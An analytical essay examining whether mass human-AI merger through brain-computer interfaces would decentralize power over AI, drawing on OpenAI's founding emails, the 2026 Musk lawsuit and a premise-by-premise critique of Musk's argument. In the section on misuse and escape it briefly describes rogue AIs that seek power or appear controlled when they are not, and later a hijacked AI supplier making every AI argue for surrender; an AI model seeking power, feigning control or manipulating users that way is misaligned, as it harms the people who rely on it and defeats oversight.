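# Mass human-AI merger as a way to decentralize power over AI

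## What it means to merge with AI and to hold power over it

Mass human-AI merger is a proposal to prevent any person or small group from monopolizing artificial intelligence (AI) by having everyone merge with an AI. Merging means coupling a person and an AI so closely that the AI works as part of that person's thinking. Most versions rely on a brain-computer interface (BCI), a device that connects the brain to a computer and reads signals from the brain, writes signals into it, or both. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI and the founder of the implant company Neuralink, told his OpenAI co-founder Sam Altman in *Elon Musk on How to Build the Future* (2016) that people with such links need not worry about an "evil dictator AI because we are the AI, collectively". In Axios' *Elon Musk* (2018), he described the goal as a "democratization of intelligence" that would stop governments and large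 corporations from monopolizing it.

Whether the claim holds depends on how close the coupling has to be, and on what a monopolist of AI would actually hold.

### Degrees of coupling

Coupling between a person and an AI can vary in speed, continuity and direction. A chatbot is loosely coupled to its user, who types a question, waits and reads the answer. Nothing passes between them once the user closes the window.

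A user might tell an agent once to keep a calendar free of clashes and answer routine mail, and the agent then keeps working while the user sleeps. It may well exchange less information with the user's mind than a chatbot does, since the user learns what it did only afterwards, or never. An agent can therefore do far more for someone than a chatbot can without being any closer to a merger.

Wearable devices collect signals from the body all day without surgery. Erler and Müller (2025), in *AI as IA*, describe a BrainCo headband that picks up electrical activity through the scalp and gives teachers a reading of each pupil's attention. Some Chinese schools have tried it, amid controversy, and researchers have questioned how well such headsets measure anything. Even if the readings were perfect, it would be the teacher who received information about the child. The wearer is more closely coupled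 to the technology than a chatbot user is, but gains no power from it.

An implant that reads motor signals, the brain activity behind movement, comes next. In January 2024, Noland Arbaugh, who was paralyzed from the neck down in an accident, became the first person to receive Neuralink's device. According to Vance in *The Merge*, a surgeon opened Arbaugh's skull, a robot sewed electrode threads into his motor cortex, and he can now move a cursor by thinking about where it should go. (Neuralink has since worked with more than 30 participants, according to Silverman in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*.) The device works as a hands-free mouse, and when Arbaugh uses it to open a chatbot, he gets the same chatbot as everyone else. Vance therefore greatly overstates what the device does when he writes that other people reach AI through chat windows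 and agents while Arbaugh has it "fused right into his brain".

A two-way link to cognition, in which an AI's output would arrive as something like a memory or a thought, remains hypothetical. The US Government Accountability Office's *On the Horizon* (2026) lists direct brain-to-brain communication and the rapid acquisition of new skills among the things future implants might allow, but notes that only people with certain medical needs can get a neural implant now. Merge Labs, a company Altman co-founded to link brains and computers, raised $252 million in January 2026. According to Bloomberg's *Altman’s Merge Raises $252 Million to Link Brains and Computers* (2026), Silicon Valley expects people to be willing, "and perhaps compelled", to augment their brains to use advanced AI. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) describes BCIs more gently, as a natural way for anyone to interact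 with AI.

Philosophers ask whether any of this changes the person or only provides a better tool. On the usual view, as Erler and Müller describe it, a calculator does arithmetic for its owner without making the owner better at it. They reserve "enhancement" for technology that alters someone's own functioning, and use "intellectual augmentation" for the wider class that includes mere aids to better decisions. The wider class matters more for questions of power, because a person who wins a lawsuit with an AI's help has won it whether or not the AI made that person any smarter. The distinction does matter if someone takes the tool away, since a person whose own abilities haven't improved then loses the advantage.

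### Reading from the brain and writing to it

A BCI of the kind in human trials measures brain signals, decodes what the user intends and sends a command to a device (GAO, *Brain-Computer Interfaces*, 2024). *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes the decoding step in unusual detail. The participant was a 45-year-old man whose amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) had paralyzed him and severely impaired his speech. Surgeons placed four arrays of 64 electrodes each in the part of his motor cortex that controls speaking. When he tries to talk, the electrodes record the firing of nearby neurons. A computer divides the recording into short slices, and every 80 milliseconds a neural network estimates which English speech sound he is trying to make. A language model then picks the most likely sequence of words from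 a vocabulary of more than 125,000. To control a pointer, he imagines moving his right hand, and two other decoders turn that neural activity into pointer movements and clicks. Because neural signals drift over time, the speech decoder keeps recalibrating itself in the background.

This system displays words only when the man attempts a sentence, which he can do silently, so it does not read his thoughts in general. The link already uses AI to guess his words. A wrong guess can still be fluent English. One output that he rated "mostly correct" was "he was also creating a video game for killer whales". He could correct such sentences on screen, and did so more than 23,000 times.

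Writing, as opposed to the reading described so far, means stimulating the nervous system so that the person senses something or the brain behaves differently. Surgeons have done this for years. The review *Neural vs Neuromorphic Interfaces* gives the examples of deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease and cochlear implants, which provide a sense of sound to people with hearing loss. Definitions of a BCI differ on whether writing counts. GAO left stimulation out of its 2024 assessment, while *Securing U.S. Leadership in Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026), by staff of the US National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, includes devices that record, provide input, or do both.

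A merger needs a link that can write to the brain as well as read from it. With a link that only reads, a person can give an AI orders without using their hands, but the AI's answer still comes back through the eyes and ears at the ordinary pace. Writing to the brain is crude at present. *Intracortical Microstimulation in Brain–Computer Interfaces* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reviews what tiny currents delivered inside the cortex can do. In the area that handles touch, they produce tingling or pressure at particular places on the body. In the visual area, they produce spots of light, which researchers have arranged into simple shapes and letters that a blind volunteer could tell apart. Artificial touch can fade in under a minute if the stimulation is continuous.

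The same review contains the best evidence for optimists. Stimulation can be useful without imitating the brain's own code, because animals can learn a new one. Rats learned to find targets using an infrared sensor whose output varied the frequency of pulses in their touch cortex, and they could still feel their whiskers. But these animals learned through rewarded training on narrow tasks, and Hu and colleagues conclude that such a signal is a task-dependent channel, with no sign yet of a code that would carry over to anything else. Receiving an argument this way would require far more than these experiments have shown.

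### Four meanings of "democratizing AI"

Musk called the aim democratization, a word AI companies use in several senses. Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023) sorted these uses into four kinds in *Democratising AI*.

The most common meaning of power over AI is access, or being able to use an AI regardless of who owns it or can withdraw it. Microsoft meant this when it promised to put intelligence into every application on every device. Another meaning is the ability to modify AI or help build it. Open-weight models help with this because anyone can download their trained parameters, but they are of little use to people without the hardware and skill to run them. Building the language model BLOOM, for example, took more than 1,000 volunteers, a year of work, French government money and a company, Hugging Face, to coordinate the project.

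A third meaning concerns income. Governments could tax AI firms and pay everyone a basic income, or firms could adopt a "Windfall Clause", a binding commitment to give away a meaningful part of their profits in any year they exceeded, say, 1% of the world's economic output. Donating profits shares a firm's money but not control of the firm. Owning voting shares goes further, because it lets people replace the management.

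The last meaning is a say over the rules on who may build AI, what it may do, and how widely anyone may release it. Legislatures can provide that say, as can assemblies of citizens who are drawn by lot and hear experts before they decide. Seger and colleagues give this meaning precedence because a public with a real say might choose to restrict the other three, as publics already do with some medicines. They suggest saying "broad accessibility" when a speaker means only that everyone can get the product. In *Democratic AI is Possible*, Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2024) likewise argue that effective democratization requires democratic governance of AI.

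Their ranking assumes institutions that can learn what the public wants and bind the firms. Someone who distrusts governments as much as corporations, as Musk's 2018 remark suggests he did, has a reason to prefer a capability in his own head to one vote among millions. That is a serious position, but anyone defending it has to show that the capability brings control. In the 2016 interview Musk defined democratization as no company or small group having control over advanced AI, and within a minute or two he was describing it as making AI "widely available", although neither implies the other.

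### Four kinds of power over AI

Control over an AI includes deciding what it is trained to refuse, what it recommends, and whose interests it favors when interests clash. Erler and Müller point out that the maker of an AI adviser could program it to nudge users toward choices that profit the maker or its business partners. Those users would still have access to the AI and might never notice the nudging.

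Deciding who may use an AI is a separate power, and a developer can lose it. In 2023 Meta restricted the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers. The weights leaked within about a week, and after that Meta could no longer decide who used the model. A developer that keeps its model on its own servers and sells only the answers can still decide who uses it.

Power over AI also depends on compute, meaning the machines and running time needed to train and run AI models. A person with a perfect copy of a large model but no machines to run it on can do very little with it. Seger and colleagues mention limiting compute as a way to keep dangerous actors from building or altering large models. Whoever owns the machines can also limit access to them for worse reasons.

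The remaining kind of power is the power to use an AI to do things one could not otherwise do. Ordinary users have this power, and it matters. Seger and colleagues give the example of people with little schooling who can now draft a formal complaint. The extent of this power depends on which model a person can use, how much compute is behind it, and the person's own money and position.

Giving many people access to AI does not necessarily decentralize power over it, if decentralization means that no person, firm or government can impose its will on the rest by controlling AI. Suppose a billion people rely every day on one AI service, run by a single firm in its own data centers. All of them can act with the AI, but the firm alone decides how to train it and who gets it. The firm can switch the service off, cut off one customer or a whole country, change overnight what the system recommends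 to everybody, and reserve a stronger version for itself.

The firm still faces some limits. It needs its customers' money, and they can leave if a rival sells something as good. Courts may also restrain it. But these checks come from competition and law, and their strength has little to do with how many people have an account.

If the same billion people received the same service through an implant, the coupling would be tighter but the firm would keep all its powers. Users would find it harder to leave, and losing the service would hurt them more. Something similar has already happened on a small scale. GAO's 2024 assessment reports that some trial participants had a BCI removed because no money or medical support was available once the trial ended. Closer coupling does not by itself transfer any of the firm's powers to users, so an advocate of merger has to show either that some of those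 powers would also transfer, or that augmented people could do so much with their AIs that the firm would no longer dare to use its powers.

### Misuse by a few, and escape from everyone

Advocates of merger offer it as protection against two dangers. One is that a few people will control AI and use it to dominate everyone else. The other is that humans will lose control of AI altogether because they have failed to solve the control problem, which is how to make sure that an AI more capable than people still does what people want. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) treats these dangers separately. It places the concentration of power through surveillance and censorship under malicious use, where someone intends the harm. Under "rogue AIs" it describes systems that pursue a flawed objective to extremes, drift from their original goals, seek power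 because it helps with almost any goal, or appear to be under control when they are not.

Musk's 2016 account covered both problems. He worried first about a dictator or an intelligence agency stealing a powerful AI, then added that merger, if anyone who wanted it could have it, would "solve the control problem as well". Merger is supposed to protect against domination by giving everyone enough ability to resist, and against escape by leaving the AI with no will apart from the person's.

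Solving one of these problems can leave the other untouched or make it worse. An AI that obeys its owner perfectly is under control, but if the owner is a dictator, that obedience is dangerous. If everyone had a capable but unreliable AI in their head, nobody would have a monopoly, but people would have little control over the AIs. The remedies can also conflict. Hendrycks and colleagues want to restrict access to the most dangerous models, because when many people hold a destructive technology, it takes only one of them to use it. People who mainly fear monopoly will tend to want access spread as widely as possible.

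The claim that nobody can monopolize AI if everyone merges with it addresses the danger that a few people will dominate everyone else. The danger that AI will escape human control still matters to this claim, because an AI that has stopped acting for the person it is linked to adds nothing to that person's power, however many other people are also linked to an AI.

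## OpenAI's founding idea of AI as an extension of individual wills

OpenAI launched in December 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory with Musk and Altman as co-chairs. In its founding statement, *Introducing OpenAI*, OpenAI (2015) said it wanted AI to be "an extension of individual human wills", spread as broadly and evenly as possible. The case for merging everyone with AI grew out of the idea behind this statement, which is that one person can't easily use AI to rule others if it serves many separate people.

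The founders' emails show how they arrived at the phrase. Musk's lawsuit against Altman made many of these emails public, OpenAI published others on its blog in 2024, and *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects both sets. The record is incomplete, since the two sides released it during their dispute and some passages are redacted. But the founders wrote these emails to one another before the lawsuit gave them a case to argue.

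### From "individual empowerment" to the published sentence

On May 25, 2015, Altman wrote to Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". In that case, he wrote, it would be good for someone other than Google to develop it first. On June 24, he proposed that the new lab's mission be to create the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment", which he described as "the distributed version of the future that seems the safest".

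Altman's plan for governing the lab was much less distributed. A foundation would own the technology and use it "for the good of the world". Five people would decide what that meant when it wasn't obvious: Musk, Altman, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Musk answered, "Agree on all". In November Altman added that the bylaws would require the board's consent before the lab released any technology that might endanger humanity. The founders meant to spread the use of AI widely while a handful of trusted people kept control of it, and neither Altman nor Musk seems to have seen a tension there.

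According to an extract from Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk published in Time, Musk later told Isaacson that his motive was to create "something like a Linux version of AI", after the free operating system that anyone may copy and change, so that no person or corporation would control it. At the dinner in Palo Alto where he and Altman decided to start the lab, they discussed whether a few AI systems run by big corporations would be safer than many independent ones.

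The phrase about wills first appears in a draft that Musk sent on December 8, three days before the launch. He cared about the opening paragraphs because the press would quote them, and he told Altman that the whole point of the announcement was to attract top talent. He wrote that the lab would spread AI technology as widely as it could, "as an extension of all individual human wills", to ensure that the power of digital intelligence "is not overly concentrated" and that it evolves toward "the future desired by the sum of humanity".

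Altman replied about an hour later with a shorter version. He kept the idea of AI as an extension of individual wills, dropped the reference to the sum of humanity, and ended with the hope that AI would "not be concentrated in the hands of the few". The published statement replaces that ending with the words about broad and even distribution.

These look like copy edits, but they changed what anyone could later hold OpenAI to. In Musk's draft, spreading the technology was a means, and the end was that nobody should have too much power. The published sentence contains only the means. A company that gave everyone access and kept all the control would satisfy it, and would defeat the purpose Musk had written down three days earlier. (His own wording had a hole in it as well. Individual wills conflict, and he offered no way of adding them up into one desired future.)

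### "As possible" or "as is possible safely"

The published sentence has two versions. On OpenAI's website it now ends "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible", but it ends "as is possible safely" in the copy of the press release that Conn (2015), in *OpenAI Announced*, reproduced for the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety organization, on the day of the launch. Durusau (2015), in *Introducing OpenAI*, copied the web page onto his blog just before midnight that day, with the same ending. MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* also quotes that ending from OpenAI's site, and Future Timeline's *OpenAI* (2015) still had it on December 16.

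The launch text therefore included "safely", and someone at OpenAI later removed it. The shorter ending appears as early as December 17, when the blogger Scott Alexander quoted it in an essay arguing that open AI research would help the most careless developers (Alexander (2015), in *Should AI Be Open?*). But he had joined two sentences of the statement, so he may have trimmed the ending himself. OpenAI has certainly edited other parts of the page, because the launch-day copies give a Twitter handle and a contact address that it no longer shows. It is unknown who removed the word, when, or why. An edit for style is as plausible as a change of view, because "as is possible safely" is clumsy English.

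The edit shows very little about the founders' intentions, since they had already agreed in private that the board could block a dangerous release. But the word matters to the idea itself, because if AI is to spread only as far as is safe, somebody has to judge what is safe, and that person or body holds a power over AI that isn't distributed.

### What it takes to extend someone's will

Around the time of the launch, Musk and Altman gave an interview to the journalist Steven Levy, which Alexander quotes at length. Musk said there were two schools of thought, one favoring many AIs and the other a small number, and "we think probably many is good". He added that it was also good "to the degree" that people could tie AI to "an extension of individual human will". He was right to separate the two points, because a million AIs could all work for one company, and having many would then protect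 nobody. Tying each AI to a different person determines whose purposes it serves, and Musk's "to the degree" means the tie could be loose or tight.

Altman told Levy that the best path was "individual empowerment and making humans better", with AI freely available to everyone and no single entity "a million times more powerful than any human". He said he expected OpenAI's work to surpass human intelligence, but that it would be open source and usable by everyone.

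A fact checker from *Wired* asked whether OpenAI thought the best defense against a malicious AI in private hands was to put the most sophisticated AI in as many hands as possible. On March 21, 2016, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's first chief technology officer, sent Musk his proposed answer. He wrote that extending individual human wills was the most promising path because "many agents with about the same capabilities" could "keep any one bad actor in check". He added that he wouldn't claim to have all the answers. Musk replied, "Sounds good".

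Brockman's argument also relies on the unstated assumption that enough of the other agents will want to stop the bad one, notice in time, and be able to act together. The condition he did state, equal capabilities, is already hard to meet. A single company with a far better AI would violate it, even if everyone else had the same AI.

It is also unclear whether Brockman's "agents" are AIs or people equipped with AI. If he meant AIs, they could in principle restrain one another without being tied to anybody, so the part about human wills is unnecessary. If he meant people equipped with AI, each AI must reliably do what its user wants, so the control problem remains for each individual AI.

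The founding statement most strongly supports reading the phrase as a commitment to open research. OpenAI promised to strongly encourage its researchers to publish papers, blog posts and code, and promised to share any patents with the world. Publication extends the will of people who can read a technical paper and have the machines to act on it. Everyone else needs a product that takes instructions and carries them out. A product reaches far more people than a paper does, but makes them dependent on whoever supplies it.

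A tight personal link between mind and machine would fit the word "extension" more literally than either of these, but the founding statement doesn't mention brains, implants or interfaces, and its logic doesn't need them. People have long extended their wills through employees, lawyers and written instructions. OpenAI came closest to defining the idea in June 2016, when it announced that it would measure its research by how well an agent can do what its user intends "in a wide range of environments" (OpenAI, 2016). A program on a laptop can score perfectly on that metric. Musk added the implant in his merger proposal later that year.

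In the June 2016 announcement, OpenAI also changed its aim from distributing AI, as it had proposed six months earlier, to distributing AI's benefits. It gave its mission as building safe AI and ensuring that "AI's benefits are as widely and evenly distributed as possible". Brockman had made the same change in his answers to *Wired*, writing that OpenAI might not always give away its research but would give away "all the benefits". OpenAI's 2018 Charter likewise has a commitment headed "Broadly distributed benefits".

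The founders' reason for thinking distribution safe doesn't apply to AI's benefits, which they soon promised to distribute. Brockman's many agents could check a bad actor only because they had capabilities similar to his. People who received only AI's benefits, such as cheaper goods or better health, would be better off but still unable to restrain anyone. Similarly, a patient can benefit from a medicine without being able to make it or stop others from misusing the chemistry.

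### Less openness and more hardware

Openness was the first part of the idea that OpenAI backed away from. On January 2, 2016, three weeks after the launch, Musk forwarded an email from a sender whose name is blacked out. The sender warned that open-sourcing AI would not solve the safety problem and might make it worse, and linked to Alexander's essay. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, took the point seriously. He summarized the worry as a "hard takeoff", a very rapid jump in an AI's abilities. If a safe AI is harder to build than an unsafe one, publishing everything makes it easy for someone unscrupulous with an overwhelming amount of hardware to build the unsafe kind.

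Sutskever wrote that OpenAI should therefore become less open as it got closer to building AI. He said the "Open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, "but it's totally OK to not share the science". He thought sharing everything was still the right strategy in the short and perhaps the medium term, "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later.

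This exchange has cast doubt on both men's later accounts of what OpenAI promised, but Sutskever's reasoning, though limited, was sound. He had noticed that a published method is most valuable to whoever owns the most computers. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had since moved to Tesla, drew a harsher conclusion in January 2018. He told Musk that a lab that did open research but couldn't compete might be helping Google "for free", because Google could copy any advance almost immediately and run it at a larger scale.

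OpenAI's first large supply of computing made it dependent on the kind of corporation it had set out to balance. In September 2016 Altman sent Musk the terms of a proposed deal with Microsoft. OpenAI would get $60 million worth of computing over three years for $10 million, and in return would evaluate Microsoft's software tools and "evangelize" its cloud. Musk wrote that this made him "feel nauseous". He preferred to have no contract, even though it meant that "they can turn us off at any time", so long as OpenAI could also walk away. Altman explained that the team wanted more certainty. Within days Microsoft offered a $50 million arrangement with no promotional duties. Either side could end it at any time, so Microsoft could still cut off OpenAI's computing. Musk agreed, provided Microsoft didn't use the deal in its active messaging, a condition that protected OpenAI's reputation for independence.

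By 2017 the founders were openly seeking a lead. Sutskever explained in June that engineers had learned to combine hundreds of processors to run one very large experiment quickly. Academic labs had once been able to compete with Google, he said, because a big cluster only let Google run more experiments, not bigger ones. Now a lab needed a cluster at least 10 to 100 times larger than before to stay competitive. OpenAI had 600 GPUs, the chips used for training AI, against an estimated 100,000 at Google's Brain group. In a plan he sent to Musk and Brockman in July, he proposed that OpenAI get to 5,000 as soon as possible and "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage", perhaps through exclusive access to the designs of the chip company Cerebras.

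An overwhelming advantage is hard to reconcile with many agents of about equal capability. The founders' best defense is that they had planned a sequence. In his June 2015 email, Altman already proposed that the lab create the *first* general AI and only then use it to empower individuals. A lab that came second would have nothing to distribute that the winner didn't already have. But the plan is dangerous in the period between winning and distributing, when the lab would hold the concentrated power that distribution was meant to prevent, and everyone else would have to trust whoever ran it.

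### Who would control OpenAI

The founders faced that problem in the late summer of 2017, when they were negotiating over a for-profit company because they had come to think a nonprofit couldn't raise enough money for hardware. On August 28, Shivon Zilis, who was carrying messages between the two sides, told Musk that Brockman and Sutskever would not give up their demand for an "ironclad agreement" that no single person would have absolute control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. They would accept near-full control by Musk for two or three years if he put in enough time. Musk replied that this was "very annoying" and that they should go and start a company.

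The talks resumed anyway. In early September, Brockman told Zilis that Musk sounded "fairly non-negotiable" about owning 50 to 60 percent of the equity. On September 13, Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but that he expected this to change quickly as the board grew to 12 or perhaps 16 people, giving him about a quarter of the influence. If everyone else on such a board were truly against him and his allies, he wrote, "we should probably lose".

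A week later Sutskever and Brockman told him they couldn't accept it. They wrote that the proposed structure gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had assured them he didn't want that, but had shown during the negotiation that control was extremely important to him, and they feared he would keep it when the time came. They all worried that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's DeepMind, could create an AGI dictatorship, so Sutskever and Brockman argued that it was a bad idea to "create a structure where you could become a dictator if ...". They also didn't understand why the title of CEO mattered so much to Altman, and asked how AGI connected to his political goals. Musk replied within ten minutes that he had had enough, and would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to staying.

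I would not read this as proof that Musk was plotting to rule the world.

He had written down a plan for diluting his own power, and most founders want control at the start. But his colleagues objected that the world would have only his intentions to rely on, though they weren't accusing him of bad ones. The same objection applies to anyone who holds a decisive lead in AI and promises to share it later.

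The for-profit plan lapsed for the time being, and OpenAI stayed a nonprofit. In January 2018 Musk told the others that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google". He endorsed Karpathy's suggestion of attaching it to Tesla, which he called the only path with any hope of matching Google, though he thought the chance of becoming a "counterweight" was small. He was now hoping for a single rival to Google, rather than the many roughly equal agents that OpenAI had aimed for in 2015. He left the board in February.

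### The 2026 trial

Musk sued in 2024, and the case came to trial in Oakland, California, in April 2026. He had put $38 million into OpenAI in its first years, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), and he accused Altman and Brockman of turning it into a moneymaking business behind his back. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that his lawyer told the jury the two men, with Microsoft's help, "stole a charity" whose mission was to develop AI safely and openly. Musk wanted up to $134 billion in "ill-gotten gains" returned. He also wanted Altman off the nonprofit's board and both men out of their posts at the for-profit company, according to WYSU (2026).

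Before the trial, OpenAI argued in its motion for summary judgment that there was no charitable trust for Musk to enforce and that he had no standing to bring the claim (OpenAI, 2025). In court, its lawyers said his donations had been unconditional and that he had himself proposed a for-profit structure in which he would keep control. Musk testified that he had supported a for-profit entity (KTVU, *Live updates*, 2026). He said he objected to letting it overshadow the nonprofit and enrich its leaders. That testimony fits the 2017 emails, in which the two sides disagreed far more about who would control OpenAI than about whether it should make money.

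On May 18, after less than two hours, the nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. That was the first question on the verdict form, and they never weighed the rest of the case, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding. Musk called the outcome a "calendar technicality" and announced an appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026). There seems to be no public report of a ruling on the appeal yet.

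The verdict is therefore no evidence of whether OpenAI kept to its founding statement. A win for Musk would not have settled much about the idea either, because the claims at trial concerned a charitable trust and unjust enrichment. A court could have fully enforced the trust without deciding whether spreading AI among individuals stops anyone from dominating them.

### What OpenAI's leaders now promise

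OpenAI's leaders still describe their purpose in much the same terms as in 2015. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) writes that either a small handful of companies will hold power by controlling superintelligence, or people will hold it "in a decentralized way". He wants OpenAI to get truly general AI to as many people as it can. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), promise to "give everyone on Earth a personal AGI" to use however they choose, without asking anyone to have an implant. They also want AI to remain under human control and to leave people to decide what is worth doing.

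The company's defense of its record is that its products already do what the founders set out to do. In its public policy agenda OpenAI describes itself as committed to making its technology "freely and safely accessible", and offers its user base as evidence. As many women as men use its tools, and more of its users earn under $100,000 than over it. (Most people in the world earn far less than $100,000, so the second figure is not a demanding one.)

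This defense has considerable merit. If OpenAI had published all its research and sold nothing, engineers at other companies would have gained most. A free chatbot reaches people who have never heard of a neural network and carries out their wishes, such as contesting a medical bill or starting a business. If extending individual wills means helping as many people as possible get what they want, OpenAI has a stronger claim to have done it than any paper.

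The founders, however, wanted to extend individual wills so that nobody could dominate the rest. Figures about users can't show whether that has happened, because they cover only who uses the service, and OpenAI still decides what the service is and who may have it. Altman concedes as much in *Our principles*, where he writes that, besides giving everyone access, the world needs to make the key decisions about AI through democratic processes rather than leave them to AI labs alone. He also reserves the right to "trade off some empowerment for more resilience" in some future period, and OpenAI would presumably decide when that period had come.

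Altman and Pachocki want developers to coordinate with each other, and countries to do the same, on dangers that wide access can't remove. They think there should eventually be an international organization that helps the leading AI projects reduce catastrophic risk together. One of its purposes would be to let the world slow work on the most capable systems when safety research and society's defenses needed time to catch up. They also want shared safety standards, because companies and countries find it hard to escape the pressure to compete. They reject automating everything, which they call unfulfilling and dangerous.

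Brockman's 2016 argument relied on many people with similar capabilities to keep a bad actor in check. The organization that Altman and Pachocki have in mind would instead coordinate a slowdown among the few leading companies. That could protect people who have no AI, which the earlier idea could not, but it would work only while those companies kept their word or someone else could make them keep it.

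## The argument for merging everyone, premise by premise

In a September 2016 interview with Altman, nine months after OpenAI's launch, Musk said they had founded the lab to spread AI widely, and that this "needs to be combined with" a high-bandwidth interface to the cortex, the outer part of the brain that does most of its thinking. He explained the idea most fully to the blogger Tim Urban, whose 38,000-word account, *Neuralink and the Brain's Magical Future*, appeared on Wait But Why in 2017. He gave Axios a shorter version in 2018.

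Musk never set the argument out in steps, but the three texts together give the following:

1. AI will far exceed the abilities of people who have no help from it.
2. If a few people controlled such an AI, everyone else would be in grave danger.
3. Access to AI is not enough protection, because people communicate with machines too slowly to direct them.
4. A fast enough link to the brain makes an AI serve the will of the person it is linked to.
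5. Everyone who wants a link can have one, and soon enough.
6. Many augmented people of similar strength will restrain one another.

Conclusion: power over AI stays dispersed.

### Musk's reasons

To support the claim that AI will outstrip people, Musk compared humans with other primates. He told Axios that humans became much smarter than gorillas and chimpanzees and pushed them into small habitats and zoos, and that AI might do something similar to humans. He told Urban that people who didn't merge would end up useless or like a house cat, and that a house cat would be a good outcome.

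Musk used Superman to explain the danger of control by a few people. He said it would be great if everyone came from Krypton, Superman's home planet, but there would be a problem if there were only one Superman and he had Hitler's personality. Musk granted that a philosopher king would be fine, though he said most dictators turn out to be horrible.

The case for implants rests on the claim that people communicate with computers too slowly. Musk told Urban that someone using a phone is "moving two thumbs very slowly", and he expected an AI to "go by itself" if talking to people took too long. He thought an AI would be likelier to turn against people the more separate it was from them.

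A fast link would fix this by making the AI part of its user. Musk compared this arrangement to the way the brain's cortex already works with the limbic system, which produces urges and emotions. He told Altman he had never met anyone who wanted to get rid of either. The AI would be a third layer: "It's not some thing that you offload to, it's you." Urban wrote that he kept slipping back to imagining the AI as a voice in his head.

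The comparison is weaker than Musk made it sound. Earlier in the same account, Urban describes the limbic system making someone eat a ninth sweet in a row against their better judgment. Part of a person can evidently override that person's judgment, so even an AI that felt like "you" might not carry out your will.

Musk wanted the link to be ready before superintelligence got far ahead. In 2017 he thought people without disabilities could be using one in eight to ten years, depending heavily on regulators. Finally, Urban wrote that if everyone is Superman, it is harder for any one of them to cause mass harm. This applies Brockman's argument that many agents can keep a bad actor in check to people with implants.

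### What an opponent can accept

Premises 1 and 2, that AI will far exceed people and that a monopoly over it would be dangerous, support a ban or a long delay as well as they support merging. Vitalik Buterin, the creator of the Ethereum blockchain, reported nine small online polls in *My techno-optimism* (2023). In every one, most respondents preferred delaying highly advanced AI by ten years to letting a single company, government or international body monopolize it.

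An opponent can also agree that people type slowly but deny that directing an AI takes much speed. A client can direct a lawyer with a few sentences a month, provided the lawyer is loyal and the client can check the work. Musk's best answer is that an AI, unlike a lawyer, can take ten thousand steps before the client has read the first letter. But then the problem is checking the work, and it isn't obvious that a faster connection would solve it if the client's brain still thinks at the old speed.

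It is easy to accept that people will restrain one another if they are of similar strength (premise 6), since this doesn't assume that they will be. That leaves the claims that a link makes an AI serve its user (premise 4) and that everyone can have a link in time (premise 5). An opponent will usually deny at least one of these two, but doesn't have to.

### The missing premise about ownership

The conclusion could be false even if all six premises are true. Suppose every linked AI does what its user wants, and the users are so evenly matched that none can dominate the rest, but one company runs all the AIs. That company could cut users off or keep a stronger AI for itself, just as it could if they were using chatbots.

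Musk's plan would allow such a company. Urban describes the implant as an interface between the brain and a "cloud-based customized AI system", so most of the thinking would happen on computers that someone else might own. Musk told Axios he didn't want intelligence held "in a purely digital form by governments and large corporations". This kind of implant would connect a user's brain to the digital intelligence, but the same governments and corporations could still hold it.

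The argument therefore needs a seventh premise, that nobody can use ownership of the link, or of the compute behind it, to withdraw, corrupt or far outmatch what other people's AIs do for them. The conclusion then more or less follows, but the new premise already assumes most of it. If nobody can use ownership in that way, power over AI is already fairly dispersed, and the surgery may not be needed.

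A supporter could reply that merging would help make the seventh premise true. People might fight much harder to keep an AI that had become part of their minds than to keep a subscription, and a court might treat cutting it off as an injury. That is possible, but the service's owner can also demand more from people as losing it becomes more harmful to them.

### Two cities

One way to separate what merging adds from what access to AI already provides is to ask which of two imaginary cities would be harder to take over. Each has a million residents, all with equally capable AIs, backed by equal compute and from the same sort of supplier. People in one city use their AIs through screens and speech, while people in the other use implants that carry information in both directions.

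Suppose a general tries it with soldiers and drones but no power over the AI supplier. The implants give residents some advantages. Soldiers at a checkpoint would find an implant harder to confiscate than a phone, because removing it requires a surgeon. Residents can also steer their AIs closely without slowing them down, whereas people in the screen city must either approve each step or let their agents act without approval. If linked AIs do serve their users, the implant city can act fast with less risk that its AIs will do something nobody wanted.

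The advantage is probably modest. Coups usually take hours or days, and people take longer to decide whether to risk being shot than to type their decision. The general's supporters in the implant city have implants too, so the extra speed helps plotters as well as defenders. It would matter more in a war between the two cities, which the implant city might well win. Fear of losing such a war could drive people to get implants, but that wouldn't disperse power within either city.

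Suppose the person attempting the takeover runs the AI supplier, or has hacked it. In the screen city, an update could make every AI argue for surrender. Many residents would be fooled, but they could still put their screens down and talk it over in a park. In the implant city, the same arguments might appear among people's own thoughts. In what he called the scariest paragraph of his post, Urban wrote that a hacker might change someone's thoughts, vote or identity, "and you wouldn't know it ever happened", though he expected a huge "brain security" industry to fight back. The implants would also be constantly reading brain signals, which could help the attacker find out who was planning to resist.

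A supporter might object that the experiment is unfair, because giving both cities the same AI ignores how much more an implanted person could do with it. The objection is fair for work that needs human judgment every few seconds. But an attacker who controls the supply can take that extra ability away, so it offers little protection.

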